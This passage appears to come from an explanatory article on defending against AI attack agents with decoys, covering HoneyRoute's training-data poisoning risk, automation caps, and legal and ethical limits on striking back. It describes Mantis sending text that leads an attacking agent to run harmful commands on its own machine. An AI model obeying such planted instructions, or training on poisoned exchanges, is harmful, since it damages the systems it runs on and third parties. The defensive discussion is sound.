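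An attacker could send suspicious queries through a stolen account to lock out its owner, or set off many decoys at once to hide a real theft among the alarms. HoneyRoute turns recorded exchanges into training data, which an attacker could poison, so a person should check the exchanges before training.

Operators should automate steps that affect a single session or credential and are easy to undo. People should decide whether to withdraw a model, delete a shared memory or contact customers, unless waiting for a decision would clearly cause more harm. Capping the number of automatic suspensions also helps. Once the system reaches the cap, it could block payments and outgoing messages for everyone, leave read-only functions running and call the person on duty.

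### Why defenders should not strike back

Mantis shows that a defender can sometimes take over the machine an attacking agent runs on, but doing so outside a test environment is likely to be illegal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers and makes no exception for victims of an attack. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar prohibition. The Mantis experiments ran only in isolated environments, and the fingerprinting study describes such methods as not generally applicable because they can amount to hacking back.

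Disrupting the attacking machine could also harm people who had nothing to do with the attack, because the machine may belong to a hospital or small business that the attacker has compromised. It might also belong to a security tester who has the wrong address. Mantis strikes back only after a visitor exploits a decoy, which is good evidence of an attack but does not show who owns the machine.

According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, researchers generally accept passive decoys if the operator does not attack third parties, entrap people who would not otherwise have acted, or let the decoy relay attacks. Serving false files from one's own server can meet these conditions, but giving an agent instructions that make it run harmful commands on its own machine does not, even if the defender only sends text.

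A defender can instead give the logs to the police and report the attacking address to its hosting provider. If a fingerprint points to a commercial model, the defender can also alert the company that runs it, which may be able to close the attacker's account. This is not possible when the attacker runs an open model on their own hardware.
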